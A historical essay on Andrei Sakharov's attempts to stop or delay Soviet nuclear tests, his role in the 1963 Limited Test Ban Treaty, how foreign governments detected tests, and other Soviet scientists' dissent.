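Sakharov had access to Soviet leaders because his weapons work was useful to them. His design gave the Soviet Union a hydrogen bomb in August 1953. Two months later, at 32, he became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences. The government gave him the Stalin Prize, a car, a country house and two Hero of Socialist Labour titles, in 1954 and 1956. Engineers sized the country's first intercontinental missile based on the weight of a warhead he had described in a report.

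Sakharov's usefulness also protected him. When a KGB general invited him to join the Communist Party in 1948, he refused and said that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. The biographers at sakharov.space think this would have had serious consequences for almost anyone else. Staying out of the Party turned out to help him, because, as he wrote in the 1974 essay, he was exempt from Party discipline and had no administrative duties, yet was in a position to "know and see a great deal". He had also signed physicists' letters to the leadership on scientific matters in 1952 and 1955, and had seen such objections work.

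Sakharov's standing depended entirely on the people he was trying to persuade. The decrees that honoured him were secret, and only the leaders and a few colleagues knew what he had done. The authorities would not let him attend the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. If the leadership ignored him, he had no public to turn to. When foreign publishers printed an essay of his in 1968, the authorities removed him from secret work within weeks.

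Sakharov had also learned early how little his opinions counted. In November 1955, a test of a more powerful bomb killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that the bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, replied with an obscene joke whose point was that scientists should build the weapons and leave others to aim them. Sakharov wrote that he already knew this, but that the joke made him feel it.

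### 1958: Kurchatov flies to Yalta

Khrushchev's offer to stop testing lasted about six months. When the United States and Britain kept testing, he ordered his own scientists to prepare new tests. Sakharov thought that such a quick reversal would destroy foreign trust in the Soviet Union, and that without an agreement testing might continue for years.

In September 1958 Sakharov took five proposals to Kurchatov. He wanted the Soviet Union to hold off testing for at least a year from Khrushchev's announcement, because the Americans and British had said they needed only a year. He also proposed that designers rework the bombs due for testing so that the armed forces could deploy them untested, and that the ministry drop its rule that no weapon could enter service without a test. The ministry should also, he argued, invest heavily in computers and in experiments that imitate parts of an explosion.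 A presentation posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the page of his *Memoirs* that lists the proposals.

Sakharov made these proposals as a weapons designer, asking Khrushchev to obtain bombs in a different way, not to give any up. The idea was sound in the long run. The presentation matches his list to parts of the later American programme for maintaining warheads without exploding them. But in 1958 it would have required computers and methods that the Soviet Union had yet to develop.

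Sakharov chose Kurchatov because he thought no one else had any chance of influencing Khrushchev. They talked for about an hour in Kurchatov's garden, and Kurchatov broadly agreed. Kurchatov, who was ill, persuaded his doctors to let him fly to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday. Khrushchev turned the proposals down. Sakharov did not know what the two men had said, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and never trusted Kurchatov again.

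That last part is hearsay. If it is true, Sakharov lost his best route to Khrushchev by objecting. Kurchatov died a year and a half later. The *Memoirs* put the tests a couple of months after the trip, but Soviet testing resumed on 30 September, which leaves very little time for the conversation and the flight, so Sakharov probably misremembered the sequence slightly. He admitted that the tests were a great success and technically important, so Khrushchev would have given up a real benefit by taking the advice he refused.

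Once their planned tests were over, in November, all three nuclear powers stopped.

### July 1961: the note and the rebuke

The pause held for more than two and a half years, although France, which was not part of it, began testing in 1960. On 10 July 1961, weeks before the Berlin Wall went up, Khrushchev called the leading nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that Soviet tests would resume. In Sakharov's account, the tests were meant to support Soviet policy on Germany. Khrushchev had not invited discussion, but Sakharov wrote a note and passed it up to him.

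Sakharov gave two versions of the note. According to the 1974 essay, he warned that resuming tests would undermine the disarmament talks and set off a new round of the arms race, especially in long-range missiles and missile defences. By his account in the *Memoirs*, he warned that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons, and ended by asking whether they would do irreparable harm to the negotiations. In both versions he argued from Soviet interests and diplomacy, not from the number of people fallout would kill.

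That may have been a tactical mistake. Sakharov was an expert on fallout, but in diplomacy he was an amateur correcting the head of government, and Khrushchev attacked him on those grounds. Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he spoke about it for half an hour or more, growing red in the face and raising his voice. He said that Sakharov had moved from science into politics, where he did not belong, and that the Soviet Union had to act from a position of strength, even if it could not say so aloud. He said he would be a jellyfish (a "slob" in the 1974 translation) if he "listened to people like Sakharov".

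Khrushchev did not claim that the note was wrong about the negotiations. He did not dismiss or demote Sakharov, but he had shown a room full of senior scientists what would happen to the next person who objected. Nobody else at the meeting had openly supported Sakharov. Word of his stand spread, and a Soviet colleague whose recollections appeared in Physics Today (1990) heard about it that same year. The colleague considered the official reason for resuming tests, that France had been testing, an obvious pretext.

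After the meeting Sakharov knew that the Soviet Union was about to break the moratorium, information that foreign governments badly wanted. The Soviet Union did not announce the decision until 30 August, seven weeks later. There is no sign that he considered telling any outsider in the meantime. He took secrecy so seriously that he did not tell his own father, also a physicist, that he worked on weapons or that he was trying to stop the tests. According to *58. Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American government learned of the announcement through intelligence channels shortly before it went out.

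Sakharov obeyed after objecting, and his team built the most powerful bomb in history. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) describes it as the size of a small school bus. A bomber dropped it over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961, and it exploded with a force of 50 megatons or slightly more. The flash was visible a thousand kilometres away.

The bomb's design allowed for 100 megatons. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov decided to halve the power to limit the harm to people and the environment. The biographers add that the test caused relatively little contamination because most of its energy came from fusion. That is true of strontium and caesium, but Sakharov had shown in 1958 that fusion produces carbon-14 just as fission does. By his estimate of 6,600 people harmed per megaton, the test would eventually harm some 330,000 people, and halving the power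 spared about as many.

Khrushchev rewarded Sakharov with a third Hero of Socialist Labour title in March 1962, pinned on the medal himself and embraced him. In *Patriotic Work*, a review of the *Memoirs* in the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz complained that Sakharov never seems to have asked whether it was wise to give these leaders such weapons. The complaint is fair, at least for 1961. Sakharov still trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and freed many of his prisoners, and could still suppose that the leaders knew things about foreign policy that he did not.

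### September 1962: the duplicate test

A year later he could no longer assume that, because the dispute was about weapons design. The Soviet Union had two rival design centres, Sakharov's own at the Installation and a newer one in the Urals under Yevgeny Zababakhin. By the autumn of 1962 each had built a powerful warhead, and the two were nearly identical. The ministry planned to test both in the atmosphere and then choose between them. Sakharov thought one test would be enough and that a second would needlessly double the number of victims.

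Slavsky would not cancel a test. Sakharov then proposed to Zababakhin that the Installation not test its own warhead if Zababakhin's performed as expected. This made Sakharov's objection highly credible, because he was offering to give up his own laboratory's chance to win a contract. Zababakhin's team tested on 25 September, and the warhead worked. But it was somewhat heavier than the Installation's, which the armed forces considered a serious drawback, and the ministry scheduled the second test anyway.

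Sakharov telephoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. Slavsky replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." The threat gave Sakharov little leverage because by 1962 the ministry had its warheads and a rival laboratory that could design more, and Slavsky evidently thought he could manage without him.

Sakharov then managed to reach Khrushchev by phone in Ashkhabad, in Soviet Central Asia. Time's *The Dissident ANDREI SAKHAROV* dates the call to 25 September and reports that Sakharov told Khrushchev the test was pointless and would kill people for no reason, and that Khrushchev promised to inquire about postponing it. Sakharov also spoke to one of Khrushchev's close advisers the next day, but by then Slavsky had secretly moved the test forward by several hours and the aircraft was already carrying the bomb to its target. The bomb exploded on 27 September according to sakharov.space, and on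 26 September according to Time.

The Installation had won the contest. Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept. He said the most terrible lesson of his life was that "you can't sit on two chairs at once", and he resolved to devote himself to ending tests of this kind.

Khrushchev heard Sakharov's objection in 1961 and rejected it. In 1962 he may have been willing to consider it, but Slavsky, the minister responsible, acted before he could. Khrushchev's promise may have been mere politeness, and nobody can now establish whether he would have postponed the test. Slavsky, at least, thought the risk of interference was serious enough to change the schedule. Sakharov's direct access to Khrushchev was less useful than it seemed because Slavsky controlled the timetable.

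### How much testing went ahead

Von Hippel reports that the Soviet Union and the United States carried out 176 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, with a combined yield of 264 megatons. That is nearly three times what all countries had exploded in the atmosphere before Sakharov published his article. At Sakharov's rate of 6,600 people seriously affected per megaton, the tests would affect about 1.7 million people over the following millennia.

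Sakharov had no influence over American tests. But the Soviet Union was responsible for about three quarters of the explosive power released in tests between 1958 and 1962, and he had failed three times to stop or delay Soviet tests. The Soviet total might have been even higher without him, though nothing in his own accounts suggests it. His clearest reduction in these years was as a designer, when he cut the yield of the giant bomb by 50 megatons. He did not have to persuade Khrushchev, because the demonstration was just as impressive at half the power.

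### The Adamskii letter

The last attempt began with Viktor Adamskii, a theoretical physicist who worked under Sakharov at the Installation and had helped design the 50-megaton bomb. Sakharov once brought him a short story by Leo Szilard, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which atomic scientists stand trial after a war, and it affected both men strongly. Adamskii's 1995 essay *Dear Mr. Krushchev* describes how he and his colleagues, deeply worried about fallout, tried to persuade the leadership to support a ban on all tests except underground ones.

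The three nuclear powers had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which outsiders could not reliably tell from earthquakes, and especially over how many inspections of suspicious tremors each side would allow every year. In a memorandum addressed to Khrushchev, Adamskii proposed banning all tests except those underground. Other countries could monitor the banned tests more easily, and these were also the tests that produced the fallout, so a limited ban would deal with both monitoring and contamination. He argued that the time for it had come, provided that the Soviet Union took the initiative.

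Eisenhower had already suggested something similar to Adamskii's proposal, and Khrushchev had turned it down. Adamskii had no way to get his proposal read by the country's leaders, so Sakharov used his own authority and connections to take it to the minister. The minister was staying at a government sanatorium outside Moscow with a deputy foreign minister, so one visit reached both the ministry that ran the tests and the one that ran the negotiations.

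The sources disagree about when this happened. In the 1974 essay, Sakharov places the visit in 1962 and attributes the idea to an unnamed friend. Adamskii was still working at the weapons laboratory when the essay appeared, and being named in an American magazine could have harmed him. According to sakharov.space, Adamskii put forward the idea in the spring of 1963. The difference matters for judging whether the letter influenced Khrushchev, because the Cuban missile crisis fell between the two dates, in October 1962. In an autobiographical note in Partisan Review (1981), Sakharov said only that he had "helped to promote" the treaty.

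The letter asked for much less than Sakharov's earlier objections had. In 1958 he had wanted the ministry to change how it developed weapons, and in 1961 he had wanted Khrushchev to abandon a show of strength he had already decided on. Under Adamskii's plan, the designers could go on testing underground, the armed forces would still get their warheads, and Khrushchev could present the offer as his own. Khrushchev proposed such a ban to the United States on 2 July 1963, and the Soviet, American and British governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. France and China continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but their explosions totalled 31 megatons, less than an eighth of what the Soviet Union and the United States had set off in 1961 and 1962.

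## What the 1963 test ban owed to Sakharov, and how outsiders detected Soviet tests

Nobody knows whether Khrushchev read Sakharov and Adamskii's memorandum, and neither man was present when he made the decision. Sakharov's admirers still often give him much of the credit for the treaty. According to sakharov.space, a breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev that the powers could ban at least the most dangerous tests. The American Institute of Physics writes that he finally convinced the Soviet leaders to accept an American proposal for a limited ban. Sakharov himself said only that he was proud of his contribution, and Adamskii, in his 1995 essay, described an attempt to influence policy.

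Khrushchev had also known about the idea of a limited ban for four years. Western governments had offered one three times since 1959, and he had refused each time. If Sakharov persuaded him in 1963, it was to accept an idea he had already rejected.

### The offers Khrushchev refused

Eisenhower made the first offer in April 1959, proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which later talks could extend. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, note that this was close to what John McCone had been urging. McCone chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American warheads, and he wanted to keep testing underground. Teller had asked for a similar loophole the previous autumn. So a limited ban was acceptable early on to some of the Americans who most wanted to keep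 testing. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's offer and held out for a ban on all tests.

The Western powers again proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. An American chronology in an archive of nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, summarises Khrushchev's reply. He called the proposal a "dishonest deal". He argued that the United States had been preparing to test underground and would use the ban to improve its weapons relative to Soviet ones, and that France would go on testing and share its results with its NATO allies. He would accept a test ban only as part of general disarmament.

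In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva, one banning all tests and one banning all except those underground, and the United States offered to sign either. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the American delegate, Arthur Dean, explains that the limited treaty would be simple and quick to negotiate because it needed no international system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union, which was in the middle of a test series, accepted neither.

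James Goodby, an American official, drafted the limited treaty with Thomas Pickering. In an interview collected by ADST, which records the recollections of American diplomats, he said the Russians showed no interest in the draft for about a year and then accepted it with very minor changes. Goodby was also claiming credit for himself, since he said that offering two treaties was his idea and that he had passed his suggestions to Kennedy through the British embassy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. But his claim about the text is easier to check than Sakharov's claim about Khrushchev, because anyone can compare the 1962 draft with the treaty.

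### How foreigners could detect a Soviet test

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They studied four methods: collecting fallout with filters on aircraft or at ground stations, and recording the pressure wave that an explosion sends through the air, the shaking of the ground and the pulse of radio waves. According to Burr and Montford, the experts concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

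Foreign governments did not need such a network to detect large atmospheric tests, nor did they need anyone at the Installation to tell them that the Soviet Union was testing. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) mentions that the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. According to sakharov.space, every seismological station on the planet registered the 50-megaton bomb of 1961, and its shock wave went round the globe three times. When Dean spoke in Geneva in August 1962, the press had reported eight explosions in the current Soviet series, though he allowed that there might have been some smaller ones.

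Foreigners had little evidence of an underground test except the tremor. Alexander Akalovsky, another American negotiator whom ADST interviewed, said a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" might be a test or an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send a team to look. He said inspections were not really necessary for tests above ground because there would be fallout. Teller claimed that a country could also muffle the tremor from an underground test, but Carson Mark of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disagreed.

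After a series of American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that small earthquakes were much more common. In January 1959 the American delegation presented these findings to the Soviet side, which disputed them. Burr and Montford report that the Soviet objection was right, because the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made tests look harder to detect than they were. The analysts' work was so secret that the error took several years to find.

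Instruments also could not show what a government was planning. Foreigners could not have learned from seismometers in July 1961 that Khrushchev had decided to resume testing, or in September 1962 that the second of two warheads was a near copy of the first. Sakharov knew both. Dean acknowledged a related problem in Geneva when he said that even the complete ban would leave governments free to prepare for tests. He argued that a country had to stay ready to test as long as it had to fear that others were preparing in secret.

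The test ban did not need informants, partly because it prohibited only explosions, which instruments could detect. A treaty that also prohibited designing new warheads or preparing to test them would have depended much more on people inside the laboratories.

### How many inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections of suspicious tremors a complete ban would need. In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 a year. By the early 1960s they usually proposed 20, and later they thought 8 to 10 would be enough. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. The Soviet Union usually offered three. In late 1961 it withdrew that offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments, but by the end of 1962 Khrushchev had indicated that he might accept two or three.

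The Americans meant their figure of 20 to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 a year. If inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random and always recognised a test when they visited the site, their chances would have been as follows.

| Inspections a year | Who proposed it | Chance of catching a single hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
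|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual Soviet offer | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | Lowest number Kennedy would consider | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | American position after the Cuban crisis | 8% | 58% |
| 20 | Earlier American demand | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors could not have reliably caught a single test under any of these quotas, but a country that wanted to develop a new warhead would probably have needed several tests. Inspectors could also have improved their chances by using intelligence reports to decide where to go. If there were only 50 unidentified tremors a year, three inspections would have given them an even chance of catching at least one of ten tests. Overestimating the number of Soviet earthquakes made small quotas look less adequate than they were.

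A leak would also have been most valuable here. A miner or technician who told foreigners where a secret test had taken place would have let them use one of their three inspections on the right tremor. Under a complete ban, an informant could have made up for much of the difference between the number of inspections the Soviets offered and the number the Americans wanted.

The dispute was also about what inspectors might see on the way. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union. He wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had thought of inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. In 1962 Dean tried to reassure the Soviet delegation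 by saying that inspectors could fly in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, on routes the Soviet government chose and with restrictions on their cameras and binoculars.

Goodby recalled that the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty with only three inspections. The Americans hoped to accept fewer inspections than they had sought if inspectors could do whatever they needed once they arrived, but the Soviet negotiators would not discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted three.

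### Why Khrushchev changed his mind in 1963

Khrushchev flatly rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, then proposed one himself on 2 July. Conditions that already existed when he refused the earlier offers cannot fully explain why he changed his position.

Public protest over fallout had been growing since the mid-1950s, with large demonstrations in Britain, but Khrushchev had refused limited bans throughout that time. Protest put more pressure on Western governments than on his, since Soviet citizens could not openly demonstrate. It made a treaty more attractive as propaganda and helps explain why atmospheric tests were banned first, but it does not explain why he agreed in the summer of 1963.

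The state of the Soviet weapons programme explains Khrushchev's refusals better. In September 1961 he had just ordered a large series of tests and feared falling behind the United States in underground testing. In August 1962 another series was in progress. By 1963 Soviet designers had the results of two years of heavy testing, so he had less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests. This explanation is inferred from the timing, however, and he continued to reject a limited ban for months after the testing had stopped.

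Von Hippel attributes the treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which he says sobered both sides for a time. Goodby thought this explanation clearly had a lot of merit. But Khrushchev's first concession after the crisis was to reconsider inspections, which only a complete ban would need. The crisis may well have made him want an agreement, but it does not explain why he chose a limited ban.

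Talks on inspections failed in early 1963. Khrushchev had offered a few inspections and the Americans had asked for more, which left him looking as if he had made a concession for nothing. The limited treaty required no inspectors. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union would not accept the American demand for up to five inspections a year.

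Then in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt. Kennedy also said that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Goodby thought this reassured Khrushchev, after his bad experience over inspections, that Kennedy could speak for the American government.

The Soviet quarrel with China was also getting worse. China was developing its own bomb and did not want a treaty that would turn world opinion against testing it. Mao's representative, Deng Xiaoping, was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy that July while American and British negotiators were there. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people who refused to cooperate on such an emotional subject. As early as 1958, State Department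 analysts had suggested that a test ban might help the Soviet Union resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. But these were American guesses about Soviet thinking. When Harriman tried to interest Khrushchev in joint action against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev replied that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

Khrushchev hoped for more than a test ban, including a non-aggression pact between the two blocs, which the Western negotiators supported only in words. The historian Mastny (2008) asks in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente.

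The most likely explanation combines several of these, none of which depended on Sakharov. By 1963 Khrushchev wanted an agreement and could stop atmospheric testing without serious loss, a complete ban was no longer achievable, and a limited one would embarrass China.

### How much is left for Sakharov

How much the test ban owed to Sakharov depends heavily on when he delivered his memorandum. If he delivered it in 1962, Khrushchev either did not see it or was not persuaded, because he went on refusing limited bans until the following spring. If the date given on sakharov.space, the spring of 1963, is right, the memorandum reached the government shortly before Khrushchev changed his mind. But the inspection talks had just failed, Kennedy was about to make his speech, and relations with China were deteriorating, so even this timing is weak evidence that the memorandum persuaded him.

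The memorandum could still have reassured Khrushchev in a way that Western proposals could not. His main objection in 1961 was that a limited ban would let the United States gain a military advantage by testing underground. Soviet bomb designers were better placed than American diplomats to answer this concern, because they would have to do the underground testing themselves and had strong professional reasons to object if the ban would hold them back. Their support for the ban was the kind of surprising recommendation from a biased adviser that Calvert thought a leader should take seriously. Whether Khrushchev saw it that way is unknown.

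Scientists' influence on test-ban policy is better documented in the United States. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported to the National Security Council that a test ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of weapon and that verifying one was technically feasible. That August, Eisenhower defended his decision to stop testing to Lewis Strauss, who opposed it and had just left the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower told him that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. Historians can trace the scientists' arguments into the government through a dated report, and can read the president's own reasons in Strauss's record of the conversation.

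The evidence of Sakharov's influence ends with his visit to the minister's sanatorium. The most useful addition would be a copy of the memorandum with a date and notes by Khrushchev or his aides. Soviet drafts of the July proposal would also help. If the foreign ministry began drafting before the memorandum arrived, the physicists merely supported a policy that was already under way. If it began afterwards and the drafts repeated Adamskii's arguments, the physicists would deserve much more credit. Records of the leaders' discussions that spring might show whether they talked mainly about China, inspections or the needs of the weapons laboratories.

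Until such documents turn up, Sakharov probably deserves a small share of the credit. He may have made Khrushchev more confident in a decision that Khrushchev had other good reasons to take, or brought it forward by a few weeks. It is hard to believe that the breakthrough would have been impossible without Sakharov, because the United States had been offering an almost identical treaty since the previous August.

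Internal dissent therefore contributed little to the Soviet Union's restraint and nothing to foreigners' ability to detect atmospheric tests. Sakharov could concentrate on objecting because instruments already gave foreign governments the information a leak would have provided. If he had wanted a complete ban, including underground tests, what he and his colleagues knew would have been much more useful to those governments.

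### From private letters to exile

After the treaty, Sakharov's objections moved beyond weapons. In February 1966 he and 24 other prominent scientists and cultural figures wrote to Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, to oppose any rehabilitation of Stalin. *Chapter 4. The Turning Point*, on sakharov.space, reports that the authorities did not answer, although Stalin's defenders did not dare to defend him openly at the Party congress that followed. In September Sakharov signed a petition against a new law that would punish people for defaming the Soviet system, and sent his own telegram, but the government enacted the law.

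In February 1967 Sakharov wrote to Brezhnev asking him to release four people arrested for compiling and distributing uncensored political writing. He kept the letter private and did not show it to foreign correspondents. Slavsky told an audience of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but muddleheaded as a politician, and the ministry responded to the letter by taking away one of his posts and halving his salary. By contrast, when he contradicted Khrushchev in front of senior colleagues in 1961, he received a medal the next year. Later in 1967 he telephoned Brezhnev about pollution in Lake Baikal. Brezhnev avoided the subject, and they never spoke personally again.

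Early in 1968 Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which called for cooperation between the blocs and an end to censorship. He released it through *samizdat*, the informal network in which readers retyped forbidden texts and passed them on. The historian Roy Medvedev warned him that copies might end up abroad. Sakharov replied that he had taken that into account, according to an extract from his memoirs that Time printed. The KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, sent Yuli Khariton, the scientific director of the Installation, to persuade Sakharov to withdraw the essay. Khariton read it and told Sakharov the content was awful, but Sakharov said it was too late to withdraw it.

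In mid-June the dissident Andrei Amalrik gave a copy to a Dutch correspondent. The Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* published part of it on 6 July, and *The New York Times* printed the full text on 22 July. Slavsky suggested that Sakharov announce that the foreign publication was unauthorised and did not reflect his views, but Sakharov refused. By his own account he lost his access to secret work in August, while the Federation of American Scientists dates the loss of his clearance to the autumn. He never returned to his office at the Installation.

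Publishers printed more than 18 million copies of the essay in 1968 and 1969. Unlike in 1958, foreign readers knew who Sakharov was, and von Hippel was excited to read a call for cooperation from inside the Soviet weapons complex. Although the essay reached foreigners without the government's approval, it was still voice, because it made political arguments and Sakharov sent a copy to Brezhnev.

The authorities ended Sakharov's remaining influence as an insider when they removed him from secret work. They also made him less useful as a potential source, since he no longer learned anything new about the weapons programme. The removal also frightened others. In 1970 Sakharov and the physicist Valentin Turchin wrote an appeal to the leadership for gradual democratisation, deliberately loyal in tone. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the arrests of dissidents at home, none of the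 leading scientists who had readily signed earlier letters would sign this one. Only Medvedev joined Sakharov and Turchin. The leaders did not reply, but within weeks the KGB had installed listening devices in Sakharov's flat.

In January 1980 Sakharov gave interviews to Western newspapers condemning the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to sakharov.space, he told *Die Welt* that the Olympic Committee should refuse to hold that summer's games in Moscow unless the Soviet troops withdrew. The government exiled him to Gorky, a closed city where Western journalists could not reach him, and kept him there for almost seven years. He went on hunger strike several times, and the authorities force-fed him.

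Sakharov had promised to keep military secrets, and even in the *Memoirs* he wrote very little about events connected with classified work. Some evidence of what he told foreigners in private comes from the KGB, which recorded his conversation with von Hippel and another American arms-control advocate, Jeremy Stone, when they visited him in Moscow in February 1987, shortly after his return from exile. The Russian government released part of the transcript in 1992. Someone had underlined several passages, possibly for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. One was a general remark by Sakharov that missiles in silos carried a larger share of Soviet than of American warheads. In others, von Hippel compared the explosive power and weight of the two countries' warheads.

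## Other cases from the Soviet Union and China

Few scientists had Sakharov's access to the head of government, and few objected to anything as easy for foreigners to detect as a nuclear explosion in the air. His case is therefore weak evidence of how objectors usually fare. Three other Soviet cases and three Chinese ones are more varied. They include scientists who asked their rulers for more weapons research and doctors who spoke out about epidemics. Officials have hidden epidemics and weapons programmes in similar ways, although the two are different kinds of secret.

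### Letters in defence of physics and genetics

In June 1952 the Soviet navy's newspaper published an attack by the philosopher Alexander Maximov on "Reactionary Einsteinism in Physics". Soviet physicists took it seriously because a similar campaign had crushed genetics in 1948. That December, eleven of them, including Sakharov, wrote secretly to Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the atomic project for Stalin. They called the article ignorant and pointed out that atomic technology rested on relativity and quantum theory. Whatever Beria thought of Einstein, he had a practical reason to listen, because the first test of Sakharov's hydrogen bomb was eight months away and a purge would have removed the people building it.

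The purge never happened. The website sakharov.space credits the letter, which is plausible, but Stalin died three months later and ideological pressure eased throughout Soviet life, so the physicists might have escaped anyway.

Soviet biologists lacked the leverage that the bomb gave physicists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had used Stalin's support to take over their field, and several of his opponents had lost their lives. On 11 October 1955, a group of 297 scientists wrote to the Party's Central Committee, asking it to stop backing him. Leading physicists from the atomic project also signed. Only senior Party officials read the letter. It made Khrushchev furious, but he punished nobody, and Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy the next spring. Khrushchev still believed in him and gave him back the post in 1961. Lysenko lost his power over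 biology only after Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Within weeks Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up a Committee of Soviet Scientists, made up mostly of senior academicians. Velikhov first wanted it to persuade Americans that missile defence would not work, which suited the Soviet government.

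According to von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, the members brought a paper that contradicted Gorbachev to a workshop in Florida in February 1988. Gorbachev had recently said that Soviet instruments could detect nuclear weapons on ships without anyone going aboard, but the paper found no technical basis for this. Velikhov himself had passed the claim from another scientist to Gorbachev without checking it, according to von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) in *Citizen Scientist*.

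In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones at its main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. That autumn Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a credible outside group might come and check. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was already interested, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected its proposal. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised trying the Academy instead. In May 1986 the Academy and the NRDC agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, 100 or 200 kilometres from the site (von Hippel's accounts differ).

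The foreign monitors arrived before the Soviet leadership had agreed to admit them. Gorbachev took the plan to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities, and afterwards he suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. "Sorry, boss, they're already there," Velikhov replied. The story flatters Velikhov, and it comes from his own account to von Hippel. If it is true, he went beyond advising Gorbachev by making the decision first and relying on their friendship to protect him.

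The first recordings showed earthquakes and no tests. Foreigners learned something from them, but less than might be expected, because distant instruments had become very good. At a meeting in Moscow that month, von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording made in Norway during an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. By filtering out the low frequencies, seismologists could pick out a Soviet test a few per cent as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

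The political effect was larger. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections a year, and now Americans were living near the test site. Supporters of a test ban showed the recordings in Congress. An aide to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, later said that Perle's office disliked the project because the difficulty of verification had been its main public argument against a ban. The Reagan administration still did not join the Soviet moratorium, and Gorbachev let testing resume in February 1987. Congress did not force the United States to stop testing until 1992.

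Velikhov also got permission for an experiment in July 1989 aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. American physicists placed a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube holding a nuclear-armed cruise missile. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such an instrument so close to one of its warheads.

### The biological weapons programme

When the seismologists reached Kazakhstan in 1986, the republic also had a secret biological weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, directed by Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but was violating it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis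 1999) estimates that the system Biopreparat belonged to employed at least 50,000 people, with perhaps another 15,000 in military laboratories.

Scientists had helped persuade the Soviet government to pursue genetic engineering for biological weapons. The most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and decided that only a military argument would get it money. In 1970 or 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed genetic engineering for weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal,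 and the account of the memorandum is also second-hand. Some defence officials thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary, but Ovchinnikov and his military allies prevailed.

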